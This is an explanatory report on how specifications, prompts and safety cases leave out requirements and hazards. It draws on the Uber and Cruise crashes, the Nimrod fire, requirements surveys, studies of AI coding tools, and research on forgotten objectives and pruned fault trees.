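When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop the car in time within those limits. Two deliberate rules then took effect. The first delayed braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, because Uber was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. Under the second rule, if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

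The second rule covered the situation but left out a condition most people would take for granted, that a car which cannot avoid hitting someone should hit them as slowly as possible. But the rule may have mattered less than the failed predictions. The limits also made braking build up gradually, so by a similar rough calculation the SUV would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, rather than 39. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions and to brake as hard as it was allowed to in such cases. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

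Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, much as Boeing relied on the pilots of the 737 MAX. Its procedures told operators to watch the road and keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but Uber had no effective way of making sure they kept doing so. This operator spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works.

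### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped between its wheels, dragging her 20 feet.

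Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it clears the road. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided (IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Exponent also identified three later errors: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location (Carrier Management, 2024). Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop.

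All three are errors in the taxi's assessment of the crash, so an engineer could classify the case under abnormal inputs. But a cautious rule could have protected the woman despite these errors, for example by forbidding the car to move after a collision if it has lost track of somebody who was nearby. A test of the pull-over manoeuvre would pass without such a rule, because the car would still reach the side of the road.

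Cruise filed a recall on 7 November. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, quotes the company's description of the defect: the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was the wrong response. That description covers the unwanted behaviour, but not whether anyone at Cruise had considered a rule against it. Cruise commissioned both investigations into the accident. Koopman (2024) analyses the two resulting reports and notes that the technical one is redacted and that much of the other, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, concerns who knew what and when. The conclusion that the specification lacked a prohibition is therefore an inference from how the car behaved.

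### Why incident records may miss these omissions

There is less evidence on this kind of omission than on the other three. Lutz and Mikulski could count missing requirements because spacecraft engineers report unexpected behavior. When a booking system leaks patients' records, its owners see nothing unexpected to report. The patients may never find out, and if they do, they have no access to the developers' defect log.

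An incident's official cause can also obscure an omission in the specification. A database that assigns each incident one primary cause, as HSE's count did, would probably list the Tempe crash under operation, because the official probable cause was a distracted operator. An analyst would find the omission only by reading the description of how the software predicted paths.

A company may find no warning in its own records before somebody is hurt. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB found that Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode across all its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. None of the cars had hit a pedestrian, and the only pedestrians in the NTSB's summary had vandalised stopped test cars.

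### Qualities that people value but don't document

Surveys give a broader picture, though a less direct one. Scott, Robiolo and colleagues (2025), in *A study on reported under-documented non-functional requirements*, used 390 responses to the 2018 round of NaPiRE, the requirements survey. Respondents said which qualities were particularly important to their project and which ones their requirements documents explicitly considered. The counts in the study give these shares:

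| Quality | Important but not documented, as a share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Maintainability | 31% |
| Reliability | 30% |
| Usability | 24% |
| Performance | 23% |
| Security | 20% |
| Safety | 17% |
| Compatibility | 17% |
| Portability | 11% |

These shares understate the omission rate because they include respondents who did not consider the quality important. *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, makes it possible to exclude them for compatibility. Of the 169 respondents who called compatibility important, 70 (41%) did not document it. This is the closest figure to an omission rate in any of the surveys or incident counts so far.

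The figure is still rough, because respondents described their own documents and nobody checked them. A document with a single sentence on security counts as covering security, even if it leaves out who may see which records. But Scott and colleagues point out that some practices apply to every project, so a team may follow them without writing them down. Security did better than several other qualities, and 14% of respondents documented it without calling it particularly important, the highest such share for any quality. Perhaps company standards or customers required them to.

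Scott and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of project size, development method or type of system, but they ran 40 tests and set a strict threshold to avoid false positives, so they could have missed real differences. For example, 38% of respondents working on business systems called maintainability important but did not document it, compared with 20% of those working on embedded systems.

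A reviewer who reads only the specification may not notice that a whole category of requirements, such as security or usability, is missing. In *Ask the Peers*, Parveen, Akbari and colleagues (2026) deleted all the requirements in selected categories from specifications in research datasets. They then used several methods to rank 11 categories by how likely each was to be missing or thinly covered. Given only the remaining text, a language model ranked a deleted category above an untouched one about 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The same model reached 88% when it also had statistics on how extensively comparable projects covered each category. When the researchers thinned out a category instead of deleting it, the model did no better than chance with the text alone and reached only 64% with the statistics.

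The comparison tended to work best for categories that most projects document. If every clinic in the dataset had forgotten the same prohibition, comparing one clinic with the others would not reveal it.

Neither study had a separate category for privacy or accessibility, and the evidence on both mostly concerns what developers built. In *"Sorry for bugging you so much"* (2025), developers generally recognised the privacy concerns in tasks such as deleting a person's data, but most did not deal adequately with the copies in backups. Some assumed that others had already taken care of privacy, for example by obtaining users' consent. *SoK: Detection and Repair of Accessibility Issues* (2024) cites a February 2024 evaluation of more than a million home pages that found accessibility faults on 95.9% of them. That figure does not show how often the specification left out accessibility and how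 often programmers ignored a written requirement.

### Security in requests to AI coding tools

A prompt to an AI coding tool is also a specification, and researchers can watch people write one. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then observed 14 of them doing a programming task with Google's Gemini. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just been discussing it. (One later passage gives the number as 12, contradicting the abstract and main results.) Only two noticed security problems that the task description had not raised.

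One task was to write the part of a web service that updates a user's profile. The code generated for one developer took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The developer spotted the flaw immediately. A tester who updated only their own profile would have seen the feature work correctly. The other developer who found a problem did so by asking the tool whether any security concerns remained.

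The sample is small, and the participants had less at stake than they would at work. One said he was satisfied with the code for the study but would not have accepted it in his job. Still, the interview should have made them more likely to mention security, so it can't explain why they didn't.

Some developers may leave security out of a prompt because they have covered it in a standing instruction file, which the tool reads at the start of every session. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of these files and classified 332 by hand. Of those 332, 75.9% contained instructions on testing, 14.8% on security and 8.7% on the user interface. Some projects have little need for security instructions or keep them elsewhere, so their absence from the other 85% is not always an oversight.

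The tool can also be the one to bring up security. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined a collection of developers' chats with ChatGPT and found 102 that mentioned security. In 69 of them, ChatGPT had brought it up without a direct request. Many of these mentions were only general reminders, and the count leaves out conversations where security should have come up but neither side mentioned it.

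Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, gave 100 specifications for web applications to two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, once as written and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Automated scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application with the paragraph. Both tools were therefore able to produce code with fewer reported problems but did not do so by default. The scanners' findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Most of the improvement was in general settings such as security headers and cookies, so the study provides little evidence about prohibitions specific to one application, such as rules on which patients may see which appointments.

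The added paragraph had side effects. It asked for particular mechanisms, including password hashing and secure session cookies, and the tools often built them where they had no use. Among comparable applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of 38 included a login or session package with the paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 without it. The average number of outside packages declared per application roughly doubled. Serious warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but those about outside packages rose from 198 to 344. Andročec traced the warnings that came with newly added packages to three of them, and 12 applications that used only safer substitutes had no serious package warnings. He recommends fitting the security requirements to each application and naming the packages to use.

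## What reviewers find missing from safety cases

Tests and accidents exposed most of the omissions described so far. In some industries, reviewers also look for omissions by examining a system's safety case. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British law has required safety cases for nuclear sites since 1965, and extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

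### How a safety case fits together

A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and a context, which states the use and conditions that the claim covers. In slides on a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) turn the claim, argument and evidence into questions: what does "safe" mean, why do we think the system is safe, and where is the data?

Suppose the owners of Kletz's plant had fitted a switch to the isolation valve and then had to argue that their fire-water alarm was good enough. A short safety case might read:

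- Claim: staff will know whenever the plant loses its firefighting water.
- Context: the main supply line, with somebody always on duty in the control room.
- Argument: the plant can lose its water through a failed pump, a burst main or a closed valve, and the alarm detects all three.
- Evidence: engineers caused each of these on the real line, and the alarm sounded every time.

Without the closed valve, its switch and its test, the argument becomes "the plant can lose its water through a failed pump or a burst main, and the alarm detects both." It reads just as well, and the remaining evidence is still true, but the claim is now false. Unlike a formal proof, an informal argument can lack a premise and still persuade, so a reviewer would have to know something about water mains to notice the gap.

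An unlisted hazard like this is only one kind of omission. If the writers leave out the line about the control room, the argument rests on an unstated assumption that someone will hear the alarm at night. They might also ignore counter-evidence, such as a maintenance record of a day when the gauge froze and the alarm did not sound. Or they might extend the claim to every water line on the site after testing only one.

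Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, warned about a wording that makes unlisted hazards easy to miss. As the Military Aviation Authority summarises his argument, an author can easily claim that "all identified Hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite a hazard log as evidence. That claim is easier to support when analysts identify fewer hazards.

HSE, a regulator that reviews safety cases, has found similar problems in real ones. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the poor examples contained unjustified and implicit assumptions, and some left out major hazards, which nobody then studied. They also dealt badly with software and human behaviour. The authority gives no figures for how often HSE found each problem.

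### Three published safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) counted the fallacies in three safety cases. They chose these from eight publicly available cases they had found, because a reader could follow them without expert knowledge of the field. Two of the researchers read each case separately and noted any reasoning that looked faulty. They then combined their notes and agreed on which problems were real fallacies.

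The first safety case supported a plan to let aircraft in European airspace fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was for a proposed radioactive waste store in Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, and included the claim that the rock would stay stable enough for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study of how to argue that European airspace as a whole is safe.

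| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Fallacies | Omission of key evidence | Found by both reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 29 | 1 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 14 | 2 | 4 |

The last column comes from the reviewers' separate tallies. "Omission of key evidence" means that an otherwise complete argument lacks evidence it needs. It was the only fallacy that appeared in all three safety cases, although it accounted for only five of the 45 instances. The most common fallacy was citing reasons that did not support the claim. It appeared 16 times in the vertical separation case, but 15 of those instances repeated a single inference.

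A panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios the Opalinus Clay safety case would analyse. The safety case does not list the scenarios the panel rejected or explain why, so readers cannot tell whether an important one was left out. It also says that uncertainties were treated conservatively, but gives no evidence for this. It does state openly that it considers only future human intrusions that would be possible with present-day technology or moderate developments of it. That assumption may well fail over ten million years, but readers can see it and question it.

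The whole-airspace study contains two arguments, one of which goes region by region. Both omit what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. Both reviewers noticed this and called it fallacious composition, which means inferring that a whole system has some property because its parts do, without considering how the parts interact. Greenwell and colleagues later put this fallacy in the same category as omitted evidence. Counting the two instances of this fallacy brings the omissions to seven of 45.

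That count still depends on how the reviewers described each fault. The vertical separation case included a claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight-crew training was valid. Four statements were given in support, but three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. Greenwell and colleagues treated this as irrelevant evidence. Another reviewer could reasonably have called it an omission, because most of the evidence that the training would work was missing.

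The two reviewers often found different faults. Each of the five omissions of key evidence was caught by only one of them, and both caught just eight of the 45 fallacies. This exaggerates their disagreement, because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few instances. But even when that inference is counted once, both found only five of 31 fallacies. A third reviewer would probably have found more faults.

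Greenwell and colleagues judged the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. Without specialist knowledge, their reviewers would have had little chance of noticing an unlisted hazard in a Swiss rock formation. Their tallies also include no ignored counter-evidence, which is unsurprising because a reader who has only the argument may not know that such evidence exists. The sample is small, and both airspace cases were preliminary. The five omissions are therefore best read as a minimum for what was missing from these three documents.

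### The Nimrod fire

An accident investigation can compare a safety case with the machine it describes. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave for the UK government, examined the fire and the safety case that should have prevented it.

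Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve while the Nimrod was refuelling in the air. It could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and leak in through joints and seals to a bay where a very hot air duct ignited it. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called the loss a purely technical failure, as opposed to one caused by enemy fire. But the Military Aviation Authority notes that quite possibly no part of the aircraft malfunctioned, because on this account the valve and the duct both worked as designed. The manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, an extra air-conditioning pack in about 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, which together put overflowing fuel within reach of a hot surface.

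BAE Systems, the aerospace company, carried out the first two phases of the safety case between 2001 and 2005, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The Military Aviation Authority puts the second figure at "over 30%". The two groups overlap, because the fire hazard from the hot duct, H73, was both open and unclassified. The share of hazards with at least one of the two labels was at least 40% but less than the sum of the two figures.

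The analysts listed H73, which covered the duct, but failed to assess it properly, and the Ministry of Defence team later rated the risk "Tolerable". The analysts did not list the danger of having the overflow valve just in front of the bay. Crews had already seen fuel come out of that valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back, so the analysts had also ignored counter-evidence.

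The maintenance records contained more counter-evidence. The safety case estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. Haddon-Cave found that the couplings had leaked 30 times in 1988, and that by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

Other faults were false statements rather than omissions. The safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in the bay, but the bay had neither. It described the hot duct as operating only while the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight. It also relied on insulation that had gaps and was in poor condition in places. A false statement can also make an omission harder to find. As the Military Aviation Authority points out, anyone who believed that the bay had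 fire suppression had less reason to think about how a fire might start.

The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod could have corrected several of these errors. But the operators at its base, RAF Kinloss, did not know the safety case existed, and the full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

The 40% and 30% do not measure how many hazards the analysts missed, because the labels cover only hazards on the list. Measuring the share missed would require a list fixed before the aircraft entered service and a full record of the hazards discovered afterwards. An accident investigation mostly reveals hazards connected with one accident.

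### Whether safety cases hide omissions or expose them

Leveson, whose checklist for software inputs appeared earlier, thinks the format of safety cases encourages omission. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objection as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will look for successful tests and trouble-free flights, and may not ask what could make it crash. People assumed the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

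Haddon-Cave found that safety cases tend to argue that a system is safe instead of examining how its hazards might make it unsafe, and proposed renaming them "Risk Cases". *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other critics, who object that writers get too little guidance on building an argument and that the format does not express uncertainty well.

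Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that teams write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Kelly agreed that the safety case should start early, but observed that some teams do write it after the design is final. If the analysis then reveals a serious problem, the team may be unable to afford a redesign, so it makes the best argument it can from the available evidence. He called the result an "apologetic safety case".

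A contributor to a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, disagreed with Leveson, having seen no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. The contributor also knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to both safety-case regulators and civil aviation authorities. This experience is more relevant to whether assessors are biased than to whether authors are. The contributor did see bias in a different kind of rule, one in the industrial standard IEC 61508 that lets developers reuse software as "proven in use" on weak evidence. The Ariane 5 project trusted its inertial reference system for much the same reason, so developers can put too much trust in past success even without a safety case.

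Critics and defenders of safety cases can both cite the Nimrod accident. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe. It says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Haddon-Cave, who wrote that report, did say the regime had created a culture of "paper safety", but he also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. In his summary, he therefore blames how the work was done more than the idea of a safety case.

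The history of H73 supports him. Any reader could have seen from its two labels that the work was unfinished. But according to the executive summary, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, the Ministry of Defence team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The format did not help with the overflow valve, which had no open entry for a reviewer to find.

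Safety cases therefore seem good at exposing unfinished work on known hazards, if somebody reads them, and much weaker at exposing hazards that nobody listed. Leveson may still be right that they make unlisted hazards harder to find. Testing that would require comparing similar projects with and without safety cases, and neither Nimrod nor the contributor's experience provides that comparison.

### Turning past oversights into questions

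A list of things that others have overlooked can help authors catch hazards they left out. Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, requires developers of self-driving vehicles to write a safety case and includes long lists of such prompts for them to consider.

Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, described the standard as a list of "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives two examples, lightning striking a moving vehicle and whether the vehicle can detect a black tyre tread on a freshly paved black road. Fratrik and Nneji's outline of the standard also covers how a vehicle responds to abnormal conditions involving roads, data networks, pedestrians and emergency responders, and to conditions it was not designed for.

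A prompt makes a missing item visible. In the shortened fire-water argument, a pump and a burst main looked like a complete list of causes. If the plant's owners had to answer "what happens if someone closes a valve?", a reviewer could notice a missing answer without knowing anything about water mains. Leveson's form for describing an output worked similarly.

A safety case can contain a hidden problem even where the developer has answered the standard's prompt. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard's content, explains that developers need not address topics that do not apply to their vehicle. An independent assessor, who can work for the same company as the developers, must examine the safety case, mainly to check that it is complete and traceable. If the company uses self-assessment, experts from the development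 team judge the technical substance. Underwriters Laboratories says that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk.

The wording of the prompts also matters. Uber's engineers could have answered a general question about pedestrians, because their software predicted the paths of people at crosswalks. Only a question about people crossing elsewhere would have exposed the omission behind the death in Tempe. Prompts this specific tend to come from past failures, so they may not cover the next one.

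Kelly saw a related danger in standards generally, which is that a team working through one clause by clause may consider only the issues already listed and lose sight of its own system. UL 4600 can at least change as experience accumulates, and its contributor expected an update every year or two. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the third edition added self-driving trucks. UL Standards & Engagement also reports that a bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers of such trucks to make a safety case that the trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones.

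UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking their safety case after the vehicle enters service. They choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that can show whether an assumption is true, and they investigate unexpected results. A count of fuel-coupling leaks per flying hour would have worked on Nimrod, since maintainers were already finding leaks far more often than predicted in the safety case. But an indicator can only test an assumption that somebody has recognised. Finding the hazard from the overflow valve would have required something else, such as a rule to review the list of hazards after any report of fuel in an unexpected place.

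## Why people leave out what they know

Nimrod crews had seen fuel escape from the overflow valve, but the safety-case analysts did not list this as a hazard. When a document omits a fact like this, the writer may never have known it (ignorance), may have known it but not thought of it while writing (forgetting), or may have considered it too obvious to mention (obviousness). The omission looks the same in all three cases, so a reader has to infer the cause from other evidence.

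### What each cause predicts

Suppose the manager of the clinic in the earlier example writes the specification for its booking system. She doesn't know that a patient could open another patient's record by editing the page's address. She knows that the clinic closes on public holidays, but she doesn't think of it while writing. She also leaves out that patients must not see each other's appointments, because she can't imagine anyone building a system that let them.

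| Cause | What tends to go missing | Reaction to seeing it later | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Facts from another trade, or events outside the writer's experience | "I didn't know that" | Someone with a different background |
| Forgetting | Whatever the task fails to bring to mind, which varies from person to person | "Yes, I should have put that in" | Almost any colleague |
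| Obviousness | Whatever everyone in the writer's trade takes for granted | "Did I have to say that?" | An outsider, by asking a naive question |

Some omissions in the accident record clearly come from ignorance. Mars Polar Lander's software engineers, for example, apparently did not know about the false touchdown signals. Other cases are harder to classify. The 14 developers who left security out of their first prompt to Gemini had just discussed it in an interview, so they knew about it. They may have stopped thinking about it once they had a task to finish, or expected the tool to deal with it.

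### Listing one's own objectives

The best measurement of how much people leave out comes from research on personal decisions. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as location and the availability of electives, and ticked those relevant to them. Finally, they matched their own entries to the ticked items. A ticked item with no match was an objective the student recognised but had not written down.

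Unlike the incident counts, this design yields an omission rate. The researchers ran it three times:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | MBA programme | MBA programme | Summer internship |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Produced unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
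| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In each study, participants had failed to produce slightly more than half of the objectives they ticked ("nearly half", according to the abstract). In study 1, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had left out the one they ranked first.

Students in study 1 ranked the objectives right after the matching, so they could see which ones they had thought of themselves and might have favoured them. In study 2, executive MBA students therefore picked their top ten and ranked them about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones were their own. This time 79% had missed at least one of their top five, and 35% had missed their first choice. The delay may explain the increase, but so may the different group of students.

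Study 1 found no sign that laziness explained the omissions. If it had, the people who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, but the correlation between list length and new items recognised was slightly positive (0.18) and not statistically significant. Participants in study 3, who were choosing an internship at the time, had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult others, but they still missed just over half. The study had no comparison group without the extra week, so it is unclear whether the time helped a little. Bond and colleagues concluded that people probably need outside help, and tested several remedies in 2010.

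They also describe how Keeney began helping Seagate, a disk drive maker, in 1995 to set objectives for a software business it had built from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders and other groups they might have overlooked, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

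All 12 executives named an objective under creating the best software organisation, but only one named any concerning society, even though Keeney's prompts included society. The 36% is weaker evidence than the student figures because the executives endorsed the combined list of 39 objectives as a group, and nobody recorded which ones each executive would have ticked alone.

### Whether the master list creates the wishes it finds

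A master list may prompt people to tick things they don't care about. Bond and colleagues reply that participants were anonymous and so had little reason to look thorough, and that people would not rate items highly if they had ticked them only for show. In study 3, participants rated their ticked objectives from 1 to 9 about five days later. Objectives they had produced themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised averaged 6.8. A bogus objective the researchers had added, mentoring other employees, averaged 2.9.

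The ratings are the stronger reply. The claim of anonymity is hard to reconcile with studies 2 and 3, in which the researchers e-mailed each participant a personal list. The bogus objective shows that people did not rate everything highly, but it wasn't on the master list and appeared only at the rating stage, so it doesn't test whether people tick too freely.

Participants ticked between 46% and 51% of the master list in every study. They clearly rejected many items, but people may also tend to tick about half of any plausible list, in which case a longer list would produce more apparent omissions. Some items also overlapped. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and a student who had written "career prospects" might have matched it to only one of them, so the other would count as an omission. Overly generous matching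 may have caused larger errors in the other direction. One student matched a wish for multicultural coworkers to meeting senior managers, and the researchers think such matches made the students' own lists look more complete than they were.

Someone could also read the list, adopt a wish they didn't have before, and sincerely rate that wish highly. This seems less likely in studies 1 and 2, because their participants had already chosen a programme and had presumably come across most of the considerations before.

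The researchers attribute the omissions to forgetting. They think people form a narrow picture of the decision and list only the objectives that it brings to mind. But the results would look the same if people had left out objectives that seemed too obvious to mention. A student who thought it went without saying that a business school should be good would also tick that item later and rank it near the top. Forgetting is the more natural reading, because the instructions asked for every relevant objective and nobody was going to build anything from the answers, though the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

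### Missing branches in a fault tree

Once a writer has a list, its gaps are hard to see. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the same researchers published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree, which is a diagram of the possible causes of a failure. The failure was a car that will not start. The tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

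Other students saw a pruned tree with three of the six branches missing, so their "other" category had to cover the missing causes too. For example, students with the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". With the first three removed, "other" should have risen to the total, 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Most of the difference went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share grew from 26.4% to 43.2%.

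| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The researchers attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. People who see a tree without an ignition branch have no reason to think about spark plugs. The researchers also quoted Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and found that managers seemed to worry only about losses up to those of the largest recent flood.

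Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested two other explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. One was that a fault may fit under more than one heading, so a student who can't find an ignition branch might count a worn spark plug as an engine problem. The other was that students might trust whoever drew the tree to have included every major cause. They found that availability was the broad cause and that ambiguous headings added to it, but they could not trace any of the effect to trust in the tree.

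Fox and Clemen (2005) made a more serious challenge in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They argue that people start by dividing the total equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little. The full tree has seven categories, so each starts at about 14%. The pruned tree has four, so "other" starts at 25% however much it covers. If Fox and Clemen are right, a low figure for "other" does not prove that people failed to think of the missing causes. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a related 2003 experiment, supported this dependence on categories but found that it varied with context more than expected.

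Equal starting shares probably can't explain all of the 1978 results. A student who started at 25% and adjusted too little towards 46.8% or 61.1% would end up above 25%, but all three averages were below it. In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less common. Equal division doesn't obviously predict this, but *Support Theory* (1994) does, because it holds that people judge an event more probable when its description spells out the parts.

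Whichever explanation is right, the experiments show why the writers and reviewers of a safety case can both feel satisfied with an incomplete list of hazards. The 1978 participants even saw a category for other problems, which many hazard lists lack.

### When silence is efficient

Writers who leave something out because it seems obvious, rather than because they forgot it, have a good reason. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that unstated knowledge lets people communicate without tediously making everything explicit. This works as long as they share an understanding of what they leave out, but causes confusion when they don't.

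A simple calculation shows when silence pays. Let c be the cost of stating a condition, p the chance that the hearer will not supply it unprompted, and L the loss if that happens. Leaving the condition out is cheaper when

c > p × L

Suppose the clinic's manager needs one minute to write that patients must not see each other's appointments, and fixing the fault later would take 6,000 minutes. If the programmer has built many booking systems, p, the chance of the fault if she omits the sentence, might be 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then 0.6 minutes, so she is right to leave the sentence out. If the programmer is a novice and p is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 60 minutes, and she should write it.

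A long specification can fail this way even when each omission was sensible. If the manager leaves out 1,000 such conditions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. Leaving them out still takes less time on average, because writing all 1,000 sentences would take 1,000 minutes and the expected repairs only 600. A reasonable policy can therefore still lead to some failures, though the conclusion changes if L includes somebody's death.

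The writer also has to guess p, and the guess goes wrong when the hearer changes. For example, short waypoint names work for pilots and controllers but caused an error in NATS's software.

### Knowledge that people cannot or will not state

Requirements engineers use the term "tacit knowledge" for what a customer knows but does not pass on. *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) describes four ways this happens. Customers may withhold something because they see an advantage in doing so. They may not realise it is valuable. They may try to explain it and fail, or they may not realise they know it.

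People also leave things out for reasons other than obviousness. A receptionist at the clinic might keep quiet about a shortcut that makes her job easier. Her colleague might sense which callers need a longer appointment but be unable to give a rule, and a third might always leave a gap before lunch without noticing the habit. A master list could remind any of them to mention public holidays, but it would be less useful for a skill that nobody has put into words.

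Tacit knowledge is hard to count because it leaves no record. *Identifying tacit knowledge-based requirements* describes one indirect method, a tool called Prospect that traces finished requirements back to interview transcripts and reports of observations. Some requirements have no clear source in those records, but the people involved insist they are necessary. These probably rest on tacit knowledge. The method can find only knowledge that eventually reached the document, so it misses knowledge that was left out.

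### Experts and newcomers

Experts know more than newcomers but also take more for granted, so fewer of their omissions should come from ignorance and more from assuming something is obvious. Most of the evidence, though, covers only how well experts notice what is missing from someone else's list.

Experts are better than lay people at noticing what is missing, but still bad at it. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. But their figures show a larger difference. With the same three branches removed, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. Only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the pruned one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

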